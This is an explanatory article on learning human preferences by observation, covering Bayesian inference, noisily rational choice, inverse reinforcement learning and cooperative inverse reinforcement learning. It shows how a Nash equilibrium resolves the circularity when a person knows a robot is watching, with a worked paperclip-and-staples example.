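# Nash equilibrium in human-robot interaction: why learning preferences by observation is circular, and how equilibrium resolves it

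## Preferences, inference from behaviour, and equilibrium

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which machines learn what people want. A household robot or a recommender system can ask its user questions, but most of the evidence comes from what she chooses and what she passes over. To infer her wants from her choices, the machine needs an assumption about how she chooses. That assumption is fairly easy to supply if she ignores the machine. It is much harder if she knows that a robot is watching, because she may choose her actions partly for what the robot will infer from them. Her best action then depends on how the robot interprets actions, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she acts. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, has a standard tool for such situations, the Nash equilibrium.

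### What the person wants and what the robot believes

A woman makes herself tea or coffee while a robot watches. The robot will make her drink tomorrow, so it needs to learn which she prefers.

The preference parameter, θ (theta), determines what she wants. In this kitchen, θ is a single number that measures how much more she likes coffee than tea. If θ = 1, she prefers coffee by one unit, and if θ = −1, she prefers tea by one unit. She knows θ, but the robot does not. A reward function, R, takes an action and a value of θ and returns a number for how good the result is for her. Here R(coffee; θ) = θ and R(tea; θ) = 0. For a car passenger, θ might be a list of weights on speed, comfort and safety. In both cases, the engineers specify the form of R but not the value of θ.

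A strategy is a rule that says what a player does in every situation, given what that player knows. "Coffee if θ is positive, otherwise tea" is a strategy for the woman, and "tomorrow, make whatever she made today" is one for the robot. (Roboticists usually say "policy" and mean the same thing.)

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ. Suppose it starts at 50% for θ = 1 and 50% for θ = −1. When it sees her act, it updates by Bayes' rule:

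P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The last term is the robot's belief before it sees the action (the prior), and the left-hand side is its belief afterwards. ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot multiplies the terms on the right, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose people who prefer coffee make it on nine mornings in ten, and people who prefer tea make coffee on two mornings in ten. If the robot sees someone make coffee, the products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so its belief in θ = 1 rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

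The 0.9 and the 0.2 come from P(action | θ), a model of how the person chooses. The robot cannot observe these numbers in the scene, so somebody has to supply the model. With a different model, the same cup of coffee leads to a different belief. For instance, if the tea tin is empty, both kinds of person make coffee every morning, so the two likelihoods are equal and the belief should stay at 50%. A robot that does not know the tin is empty will still raise its belief to 82%.

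### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) posed the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

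Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms, two for the case where the agent's whole policy is known and a more realistic one for a finite set of observed trajectories. They also described the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. If the woman always picks the better drink and she picks coffee, then θ = 0.01 explains her choice as well as θ = 100 does. A reward function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by as much as possible. Alternatively, the robot can start with a prior over θ, keep all the candidates that fit, and assign a probability to each.

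IRL also assumes that the person's behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, for her own task. Such behaviour is an expert demonstration, which serves the task without regard to what the robot learns from it. The woman makes her coffee the quickest way she knows, whether or not the robot can see which cupboard the beans are in.

### Choosing with some noise

Assuming literally perfect optimality is dangerous. A woman with θ = 1 would then make tea with probability zero, so if she made a single cup while half asleep, the robot's belief in θ = 1 would fall to zero. No amount of coffee she made afterwards could raise it again, because each update multiplies the existing belief, which is already zero.

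The usual repair is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(action | θ) = exp(β R(action; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(a; θ))

where the sum runs over every action a open to her, and the number β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better one. Take θ = 1 and β = 1. Coffee gets the weight e¹ ≈ 2.72 and tea gets e⁰ = 1, so she makes coffee with probability 2.72/3.72, about 73%. With β = 3 the figure is 95%. With β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows without limit she becomes the perfect chooser again. The value of β only means something once the unit of reward is settled, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

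The β that the robot assumes determines how much each observation changes its belief. A woman with θ = −1 has the opposite preference, so she makes coffee 27% of the time when β = 1. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that θ = 1, seeing her make one coffee raises it to 73% if the robot assumes β = 1, and to 95% if it assumes β = 3. A robot that assumes β = 1 needs to see three coffees in a row to reach 95%. For tasks with many steps, the same formula uses the Q-value instead of the immediate reward. The Q-value is the total expected reward from taking an action now and continuing from there.

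*Human irrationality* (2021) describes this as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. The later paper deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and an algorithm infers a reward function from the comparisons. It proposes varying β between comparisons according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be.

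*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a principled argument for the exponential form. It considers a person who does not insist on the best option but does well enough on average. The probability distribution over her choices that adds no further assumption about her is the one with maximum entropy, which is the formula above. The smaller the shortfall from the optimum that she tolerates, the larger β becomes.

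The argument does not show that people choose this way, and the model can go wrong in two ways. The first is a bad value of β. Suppose the woman has θ = 1 and chooses with β = 1, so that she makes tea on about a quarter of mornings. A robot that assumes β = 3 and arrives on one of those mornings will be 95% sure that she prefers tea. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this kind of mismatch on simulated people. Assuming a high β led to poor inference when the person was suboptimal, while assuming a low β was a good choice even when the person was optimal. A designer who has to guess β is therefore better off guessing low.

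The second problem is worse, because the formula allows only for random slips. If the woman prefers coffee but can't work out how to use the coffee machine, she may make tea every day, and each morning the robot will become more certain that she prefers tea. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can recover the correct reward from their behaviour alone. It proposes a model that allows for systematic error, which predicted people's behaviour better in its experiments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether any reward function can capture everything that motivates people, since they also act for reasons that do not reduce to a ranking of outcomes. Noisily rational choice is still good enough to reason with, as long as we remember that it is a guess about P(action | θ).

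### Best response and Nash equilibrium

So far only the robot has had anything to work out. In this example, both the robot and the woman have a choice. The robot is bringing groceries home and can deliver them to the kitchen or the porch, and the woman can wait in either place. They cannot talk beforehand. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet in the kitchen, where the fridge is, 1 if they meet on the porch, and 0 if they miss each other.

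| | Robot goes to the kitchen | Robot goes to the porch |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman waits in the kitchen** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Woman waits on the porch** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. If the robot goes to the porch, the woman's best response is to wait on the porch, although she would rather be in the kitchen. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In symbols, the pair (h\*, r\*) is an equilibrium if

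U_H(h\*, r\*) ≥ U_H(h, r\*) for every strategy h of the woman, and
U_R(h\*, r\*) ≥ U_R(h\*, r) for every strategy r of the robot,

where U_H and U_R are the payoffs of the woman and the robot. To check a pair, change one player's strategy at a time and see whether that player gains. Kitchen with kitchen passes. So does porch with porch: whoever moves to the kitchen alone drops from 1 to 0.

Porch with porch is an equilibrium even though it is plainly the worse of the two, because the definition rules out only gains that one player could make by changing alone. The players could still gain by changing together. The definition also does not determine which equilibrium they will end up in.

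Players may also randomise. If each picks the kitchen with probability 1/3, then the kitchen and the porch both earn the other player 2/3 on average, so neither gains by changing. This too is an equilibrium, though a poor one. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, which involve no randomising (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013, lecture slides), so in those games randomising is unavoidable.

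The grocery game is a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the same payoff in every cell of the table. Their interests don't conflict, so their only difficulty is coordinating their choices.

### When one player knows something the other does not

In the grocery delivery example, the woman and the robot both know the whole table. In the tea-and-coffee kitchen, only the woman knows θ. Game theorists call this private information and often model it by adding a dummy player called nature. *Multiagent Framework*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines nature as an agent that has no preferences and does not act strategically. Nature draws θ from the prior at the start of the game and shows it only to the woman.

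Because θ is private, the woman's strategy is a map from θ to actions, with an entry for every value θ might have taken, rather than a single action. She knows her own θ and will use only one entry, but the robot does not know which one, so it has to consider what she would do for each value. Similarly, a card player deciding whether to call a bet has to think about what the opponent would do with each hand she might hold.

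An equilibrium between strategies of this kind is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. For every value of θ, the woman's action must be the best one for a person with that θ, given the robot's strategy. The robot's strategy must also earn the highest payoff on average over the possible values of θ, given the woman's map from θ to actions. When the robot moves second and sees her action, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ and computes the average with that updated belief.

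The term P(action | θ), which somebody had to supply to use Bayes' rule, is her strategy, the map from θ to her actions, or the robot's guess at it.

### From inference to a game

IRL treats that guess as fixed in advance. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed treating it as part of the problem to be solved. The paper identifies two faults in having a robot learn a person's reward function by IRL and then act on it. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. The paper fixes this by giving the robot a permanent objective, which is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, more serious fault is that a person who is only doing her task efficiently is often a bad teacher, and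 IRL leaves no room for her to slow down, explain or show the robot something on purpose.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL) treats preference learning as a common-payoff game between a person who knows their own preferences, θ, and a robot that does not. The payoffs don't reward teaching or learning directly, but both are worthwhile because each player does better when the robot knows more about θ.

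Russell, one of the four, later built a wider programme on the idea. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he set out three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he calls the games "assistance games" and says they were originally called CIRL. He compares them with the economists' problem of an employer who must design incentives for an employee, except that the robot has no interests of its own. He also lists extensions to people who are imperfectly rational, to people who do not know their own preferences, and to several people at once. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, uses the terms slightly differently. He told Daniel Filan (2021), host of the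 AI safety podcast AXRP, that he regards CIRL as the simplest case of a broader class of assistance games.

In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell explained why IRL alone was not enough. IRL assumes that people behave as though they don't know the robot is watching, but he thought that most people with a new robot in the house would behave differently because they knew it was watching.

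## Why observing a person who knows she is observed leads in a circle

The woman in the kitchen now knows that the robot is watching and that it will make her drink tomorrow. She prefers coffee, but there is already tea in the pot and she is in a hurry. If the robot copies whatever she has today, she will get tea again tomorrow, so perhaps she shouldn't pour it. If the robot can work out that she chose tea because it was already made, she can pour it without misleading the robot. She can't decide without knowing how the robot will interpret her choice.

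That question leads round in a loop of four steps:

1. Her best action depends on what the robot will do after seeing it.
2. What the robot does depends on its belief about θ.
3. That belief depends on its model of how she chooses, P(action | θ).
4. The model is correct only if it matches how she really chooses, which takes us back to step 1.

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives this as the main difference between IRL and an assistance game.

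### Two equations

Write h for the woman's strategy and r for the robot's. Then h(θ) is what she does when her preference parameter is θ, and r(a) is what the robot does after it sees her take action a. Her reward has two parts. She gets R(a; θ) from the action itself, and later she gets W(x; θ) from the robot's response x. Each player's best strategy is then:

h(θ) = the action a that maximises R(a; θ) + W(r(a); θ)

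r(a) = the response x that maximises Σ P(θ | a) W(x; θ), where P(θ | a) ∝ P_h(a | θ) × P(θ)

The sum runs over the possible values of θ, and P_h(a | θ) is the probability that a woman with strategy h takes action a given θ. This probability can lie between 0 and 1 because she may be indifferent between two actions. The first equation defines h in terms of r, while the second defines r in terms of h, which appears in the likelihood. IRL solves only the second equation, using a guess for h.

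Psychologists found the same circle in teaching. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) describe a teacher who must choose the examples that will most help a learner, and a learner who must infer the concept knowing that the teacher chose the examples to help. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) writes this as two equations. Leaving aside the priors, the learner's belief in a concept is proportional to the probability that the teacher would pick those examples for it, and the teacher's probability of picking the examples is proportional to the learner's resulting belief. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends this to several rounds, with the learner updating between rounds.

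The teacher in these models cares only about what the learner ends up believing, but a person with a household robot mostly wants the housework to go well. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) therefore makes the task the person's objective, so she teaches the robot only to the extent that this makes it a better helper. She chooses actions by the noisily rational formula, and the value of each action includes its effect on the robot's belief. The robot uses that same formula as the likelihood when it updates its belief, so her choice rule and its update rule are still each defined in terms of the other.

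### A walk on the pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a simple example. A robot watches a person walk to her destination. It knows that walking on the pavement is always fine, and it starts with a belief of 1/2 that walking on the grass is fine too. She walks on the pavement, and the robot must infer what her choice implies about the grass.

Suppose first that she is thinking only about getting there. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement for certain. If the grass is fine, the two routes are equally good and she takes the pavement half the time. Bayes' rule gives:

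- grass is fine: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- grass is off limits: 1 × 1/2 = 1/2

The belief that the grass is fine falls to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

Now suppose she wants the robot to learn the rule. If the grass is fine, she always walks on it to show the robot that it is fine. The first product becomes 0 × 1/2 = 0, the other is still 1/2, and the belief falls to 0.

More generally, if she would choose the grass with probability q when it is fine, then a robot that sees her take the pavement should assign probability (1 − q)/(2 − q) to the grass being fine. The robot cannot work out q from what it sees on this walk.

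A robot that makes the first calculation is a literal robot, because it interprets behaviour as expert demonstration. The person in the second calculation is a pedagogic person, who chooses partly for what the robot will infer, and a robot that expects this of her is a pragmatic robot. (Milli and Dragan call it a pedagogic robot.)

In ordinary statistics, what we can infer from an example depends on how someone selected it. Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker who has the concept "cat" in mind. If he picks one of the n objects in a room at random and then says whether it is a cat, each object has probability 1/n of being picked, whatever the concept. If he picks at random among only the cats, each cat has probability one over the number of cats, so a single example favours narrow concepts over broad ones. An example supports still stronger conclusions if a teacher picked it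 as the most helpful one. Shafto and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu and Denison in which infants watched someone draw balls from a bin. Unlikely balls surprised the infants when the person wore a blindfold, but hardly surprised them when she could see into the bin and might have been choosing.

With the wrong value of q, the robot makes one of two mistakes. If the woman is pedagogic and the robot is literal, it learns too little: her walk on the pavement settles the matter, yet the robot still gives the grass a one-in-three chance of being fine. The reverse mismatch is nastier. If she takes either route without a thought and the robot is pragmatic, then on half of her walks past perfectly good grass it becomes certain that the grass is off limits. Should she stroll across the lawn the next day, Bayes' rule has no answer at all, since both products are zero. (Noisily rational choice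 would prevent this.)

So far the woman has had no reason to prefer one value of q to another. Suppose the robot then carries a parcel to the same place, and its route matters to her. Its crossing the lawn is worth 1 to her if the grass is fine and −1 if it is not, and its going round is worth 0. If a literal robot saw her on the pavement, it calculates an expected value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 for crossing, so it goes round. If it saw her on the grass, it concludes with certainty that the grass is fine and crosses. A woman who knows how the robot will respond, and knows that the grass is fine, gets 1 by walking on the grass and 0 by taking the pavement, so she will walk on the grass every time. The literal robot's assumption that she would take either route is then false, because acting on it gave her a reason to choose the grass.

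### What she thinks it thinks she thinks

Beliefs nest in the same way as strategies. The robot needs a belief about what the woman wants. To predict the robot, she needs a belief about its belief. To interpret her, the robot then needs a belief about her belief about its belief, and this can continue indefinitely. According to Fisac and colleagues, games in which one player knows something the other does not generally produce this infinite hierarchy of beliefs, even when nothing changes over time.

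The higher levels can change the answer, because what the robot should believe about the grass can depend on what she thinks it already knows. Suppose the robot knows that she would show it the grass if she thought it needed showing, and it sees her on the pavement. If she believes that the gardener has already told the robot about the lawn, she has nothing to show and takes either route, so the right conclusion is 1/3. If she believes that nobody has told it, she would have shown it the grass, so the right conclusion is 0.

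Models of assistance games remove most of this regress by assuming that the prior is common knowledge, which means that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out that either player can then compute the robot's belief after any sequence of moves, for any given strategy of the person. A single probability therefore replaces the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs about the lawn.

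The person can compute the robot's belief only if she knows which strategy it attributes to her, so the two equations still have to be solved even when the prior is common knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for the best pair of strategies that the two could agree on before she learns θ. Fisac and colleagues accept that this avoids the endless recursion, provided that both sides are rational and can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which is a lot to expect of a new user. In their own model, she estimates the robot's belief from its past behavior, and they treat her errors in this estimate as part of the noise in her choices.

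### Circular, but not a paradox

The problem facing the woman and the robot resembles a pair of simultaneous equations, such as x = 6 − y and y = x/2. Each equation gives one unknown in terms of the other, but x = 4 and y = 2 satisfy both. A circular problem can therefore have a solution, unlike the paradox "This sentence is false", which cannot consistently be either true or false. Other pairs of equations have no solution (x = y + 1 and y = x) or infinitely many (x = y and y = x).

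If today's drink matters to the woman far more than tomorrow's, she will make her favourite whatever the robot does with the information. The robot's best response is to copy her, so there is only one solution. Other situations have no solution in definite choices. Suppose a woman hides a present in one of two cupboards from a child who will open just one. Wherever the child expects the present to be, she should use the other cupboard, so a solution exists only if she and the child randomise.

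When there are several solutions, the difficulty is knowing which one applies. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The natural arrangement is for each button to request the object of the same color. But if she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot should keep interpreting blue as a request for red.

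The woman and her robot want the same thing, so if each has finitely many strategies, some pair of strategies earns the highest shared payoff. That pair is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can improve on it by changing strategy alone. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) makes a more qualified claim about the teaching equations, that their solution, "if it exists", depends only on the initial table of how well each piece of data fits each concept.

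### Cutting the loop by assumption

A designer can avoid solving two equations at once by fixing one of the unknowns. There are three common ways to do this.

**She ignores the robot.** She gives an expert demonstration, as IRL assumes. With h fixed, the robot only has to apply Bayes' rule and choose its best response, and many IRL algorithms do this for different versions of the expert. This method has the advantage of needing no theory of what she thinks about the robot. But the assumption may stop being true once the robot uses it, as it did with the parcel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can happen even when she has to give up some reward to teach, and they warn designers to expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly instead of ones that earn the most reward.

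If the robot's rule r is fixed and she knows it, she has an ordinary decision to make. People already do something like this with recommender systems. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some people deliberately avoid clicking on an item because the system would then show them more of the same. He also said that he can give his own robots better information than most people could, because he knows which mistakes their inference is likely to make.

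The literal robot ignores what it could learn from the fact that she is steering it, so it still assigns a probability of 1/3 after a walk on the pavement that should have lowered that probability to 0. If the designers notice and change the rule to suit her new behaviour, she can adapt to the new rule, and the loop starts again.

Some fixed rules also prevent her from getting her message across. In the lawn example, the robot might instead start with a belief of only 1/4 that the grass is off limits. The grass is off limits, so she takes the pavement. The products are 1 × 1/4 for "off limits" and 1/2 × 3/4 for "fine", so the robot's belief that the grass is off limits rises to 2/5. This is still below one half, so the literal robot crosses the lawn, just as it would have if she had walked on the grass. Telling the robot to assume that she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation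 already assumes that she never makes a mistake. A second walk on the pavement would raise the belief to 4/7, but the robot would already have crossed the lawn by then.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling and derive it for any number of goals. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The goal is either a shape with both remaining blocks at the side or one with one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot initially assigns the other shape a probability above 2/3. If she places her block at the side, the robot puts its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot puts its block at the side. These are her only two moves, and both produce the shape she did not want.

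Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop the reasoning at level 3. A level-0 person ignores the robot, and a level-1 robot assumes that it is watching her. A level-2 person anticipates the level-1 robot, and a level-3 robot assumes that it is watching the level-2 person. In the block game, the level-3 robot treats a block at the side as a sure sign that she wants both blocks there. This holds whatever the robot believed beforehand, provided that it gave that shape some chance and that she makes no mistakes.

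Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also prove that it is safe to stop at this point under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signals, so that no action is best for the level-2 person under two different goals. The pair must also be able to do as well after the signal as if the robot had known the goal all along. The lawn with the parcel meets both conditions, since a woman who may walk on the grass loses nothing by doing so. If the grass is wet, however, walking on it soaks her shoes, and whether that is worth it depends on what the robot would have concluded if she had kept to the pavement. They say that one round of such reasoning does not in general produce an optimal pair of strategies.

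Outside these cases, the assumption leads to inconsistent beliefs, because the level-3 robot models a woman who wrongly thinks she is dealing with a level-1 robot. If she realises her mistake, she may act differently, which would make the robot's model of her wrong. Adding two more levels doesn't fix this, because a level-5 robot models a woman who wrongly thinks she is dealing with a level-3 robot. The designer also has to guess how many levels of this reasoning real people use, and Milli and Dragan found that this varied a good deal from person to person.

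The robot can soften that guess by staying unsure about how she teaches. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) proposes a robot that keeps a joint belief over what the person wants and which teaching strategy she uses, and updates both as it watches. On the lawn, with the original prior of 1/2, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she is pedagogic or is only trying to get where she is going. If the grass is fine, she then takes the pavement with probability 1/4, so seeing her there lowers the robot's belief that the grass is fine to 1/5. Its belief that she is pedagogic also falls, from 1/2 to 2/5. The 1/5 is a sensible hedge between 1/3 and 0, and it avoids false certainty. But somebody still has to list the possible teaching strategies, and a woman who adapts to this more cautious robot may use one that is not on the list.

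### When there is no circle

In many cases none of this is necessary. The robot affects the woman's choice only through W(r(a); θ), the part of her reward that depends on its response. If that term does not change her choice, she maximises R(a; θ), and the accuracy of the literal robot's model of her depends only on how well it describes her task and her mistakes.

The term has no effect when she doesn't know she is being watched, when she knows but doesn't care what the robot does next, or when the robot would do the same thing whatever she did. Milli and Dragan give the example of an autonomous car that learns to drive by observing human drivers. Those drivers are trying to get home, and most will never encounter the car, so it is reasonable to treat their driving as near-optimal for their own purposes.

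On an empty road, a driver brakes and steers for her own sake. A few minutes later, at a junction where she wants an autonomous car to let her in, she may edge forward slightly earlier than she otherwise would, because she expects the car to take it as a sign that she is going. If the car learns from this as though she were alone on the road, it may conclude that she likes to pull out early.

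## How an equilibrium breaks the circle: the paperclip game solved

When a woman cares what the robot will do next, her strategy and the robot's strategy each appear in the equation for the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that satisfies both equations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found one for a game in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The game is small enough to solve by hand, and the hardest step is finding where two straight lines cross.

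### The parts of an assistance game

The formal definition lists eight parts. The right-hand column gives each part as it appears in the paperclip game.

| Part | Meaning | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states the world can be in | how many paperclips and staples she owns, and which round it is |
| A^H | the person's actions | make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| A^R | the robot's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
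| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the new items join her stock and the next round begins |
| Θ | the possible values of θ | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward that both players receive, given the state, both actions and θ | θ for each new paperclip and 1 − θ for each new staple |
| P₀ | the prior over starting states and θ | no stock, and every θ equally likely |
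| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1 |

Nature draws the starting state and θ from P₀, and only the woman sees θ. In each round, both players see the state and choose an action. They then receive the reward and see each other's actions, and T determines the next state. The robot's strategy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, because those would reveal θ. The woman's strategy may depend on the same history and on θ.

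The value of a pair of strategies is the reward they can expect to collect over the whole game:

V(h, r) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ]

The sum runs over the rounds t, and the expectation averages over everything nature might draw, including θ. A reward t rounds from now is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 1, the second round counts as much as the first.

The paperclip game belongs to a class that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship games. These have a learning phase, in which the robot can watch the person act, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. In the paperclip game, each phase lasts one action. The person makes two items, the robot sees which ones she made, and then it makes a much larger batch for her.

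### Testing a pair of strategies

The definition of equilibrium doesn't depend on who reasons first. It only requires a pair (h, r) in which neither player would gain by changing alone. Any such pair satisfies both equations, even if someone found it by guessing.

A pair that passes also ends the regress of nested beliefs. The robot expects her to play h, she expects the robot to expect h, and every further level contains the same h. The level-3 robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had to model a woman who was wrong about the robot. In equilibrium, both players model each other correctly, and neither has a reason to change strategy.

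An IRL designer has to guess the likelihood P(action | θ) in advance, but here it is part of the solution. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), calls such a pair of strategies a pedagogic equilibrium and credits the term to Fisac and colleagues.

### Why the best pair passes the test

In a common-payoff game there is a simple way to find an equilibrium. Suppose (h\*, r\*) has the highest value of all possible pairs.

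- For any other strategy h, (h, r\*) is also a possible pair, so V(h, r\*) ≤ V(h\*, r\*).
- For any other strategy r, (h\*, r) is also a possible pair, so V(h\*, r) ≤ V(h\*, r\*).

These two inequalities define a Nash equilibrium, so the proof is complete. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) calls this result obvious and credits it to the economists Marschak and Radner, who stated it in 1972. The result depends on the common payoff. When the woman was hiding a present from a child, no pair of strategies was best for both of them, so the proof, which starts from such a pair, does not apply.

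An equilibrium is not always the best pair, since meeting on the porch was an equilibrium but not the best one. There may also be several best pairs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against treating a common-payoff game as a single decision by a central planner. That calculation gives the correct best value, but it does not show which of several equally good joint actions each player would choose alone.

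The argument therefore finds a pair of strategies but doesn't explain how a real woman and robot would come to play it. It assumes that both know the prior over θ and that each knows the other's strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish finding the best pair from solving the game, because a robot in use has to deal with a person who hasn't agreed on a strategy with it. They write that programming both players is clearly infeasible, though the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

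### What the robot makes of an expert

Suppose first that the woman ignores the robot. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each is worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all three options are worth 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

The robot now has to choose a batch. Suppose that after watching her, it has a belief about θ with mean m. A batch of p paperclips and q staples then has an expected value of

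E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = mp + (1 − m)q

so the robot can act as though θ were equal to m and ignore the rest of its belief. This is Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, which covers deployment phases of any length. The theorem needs the robot to have finished learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the general point that replacing an uncertain objective with its average is valid only if no further evidence about the objective can arrive. A robot that could still ask the woman a question would need to know how spread out its belief was, since that determines whether asking is worth the trouble.

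With mean m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. Comparing these gives the robot's rule:

- If m is below 4/9, make 90 staples.
- If m is between 4/9 and 5/9, make 50 of each.
- If m is above 5/9, make 90 paperclips.

When the robot sees an expert make two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with every value equally likely. The mean is 1/4, so 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the even batch and 22.5 for 90 paperclips. The robot therefore makes staples. By symmetry, if the expert makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 paperclips.

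An expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. Under a continuous prior that has probability zero, so if she does it, Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot reply with 50 of each, which is right if θ is 1/2. The robot gives the same reply if it assumes she is noisily rational. If she sometimes slips, she is exactly as likely to make one of each at θ = 0.4 as at θ = 0.6, and the same holds for any two values equally far from 1/2. The robot's mean for θ therefore stays at 1/2, where 50 of each has an expected value of 50 and 90 of either kind has an expected value of 45.

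The rest of the solution depends on this reply. If the robot dismissed an even demonstration as a slip and made 90 staples anyway, she would never have a reason to give one, and expert demonstration would be her best strategy. (That is another equilibrium of the game.)

### What she makes of the robot

She now looks at the robot's three replies and adds its output to her own.

| She makes | The robot makes | Together | Worth |
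|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

She prefers 92 staples to the even total when 92(1 − θ) > 51, which means θ < 41/92 (about 0.446). She prefers 92 paperclips when 92θ > 51, which means θ > 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these cutoffs she should make one of each, although an expert would do so only at a single value of θ.

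When θ = 0.49, a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, so an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples, and the total rises to 51.

She makes a slightly worse pair of items because her choice also determines what the robot does with a batch about fifty times as valuable.

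### Checking the robot again

The woman has changed her strategy, so the robot's belief about her may be out of date. If she makes two staples, the robot can now infer that θ lies between 0 and 41/92. The mean is 41/184, or about 0.22, so 90 staples are worth 69.9 on average, against 50 for the even batch. If she makes one of each, θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with mean 1/2, so the even batch is still best, worth 50 against 45 for 90 of either item. By symmetry, if she makes two paperclips, the robot does best to make 90 paperclips.

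All three replies are the same as before. The woman's strategy is a best response to the robot's, and the robot's is a best response to hers, so the loop has closed:

- h: make two staples if θ < 41/92, two paperclips if θ > 51/92, and otherwise one of each.
- r: make 90 staples after two staples, 90 paperclips after two paperclips, and 50 of each after one of each.

It is also the best pair. The robot can answer each of her three actions with any of its three batches, which makes 27 possible rules. If she plays her best response to each rule, this one gives the highest shared payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call the pair the optimal equilibrium of the game.

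In this game, only the woman had to change her strategy, because a literal robot, which assumes she is an expert, and a pragmatic robot, which knows about her cutoffs, make the same batches. After an even demonstration, the literal robot is certain that θ is exactly 1/2, while the pragmatic robot allows anything from 0.446 to 0.554. This difference has no effect because the robot acts only once and has only three batches to choose from. If it could ask her a question first, the literal robot would have no reason to.

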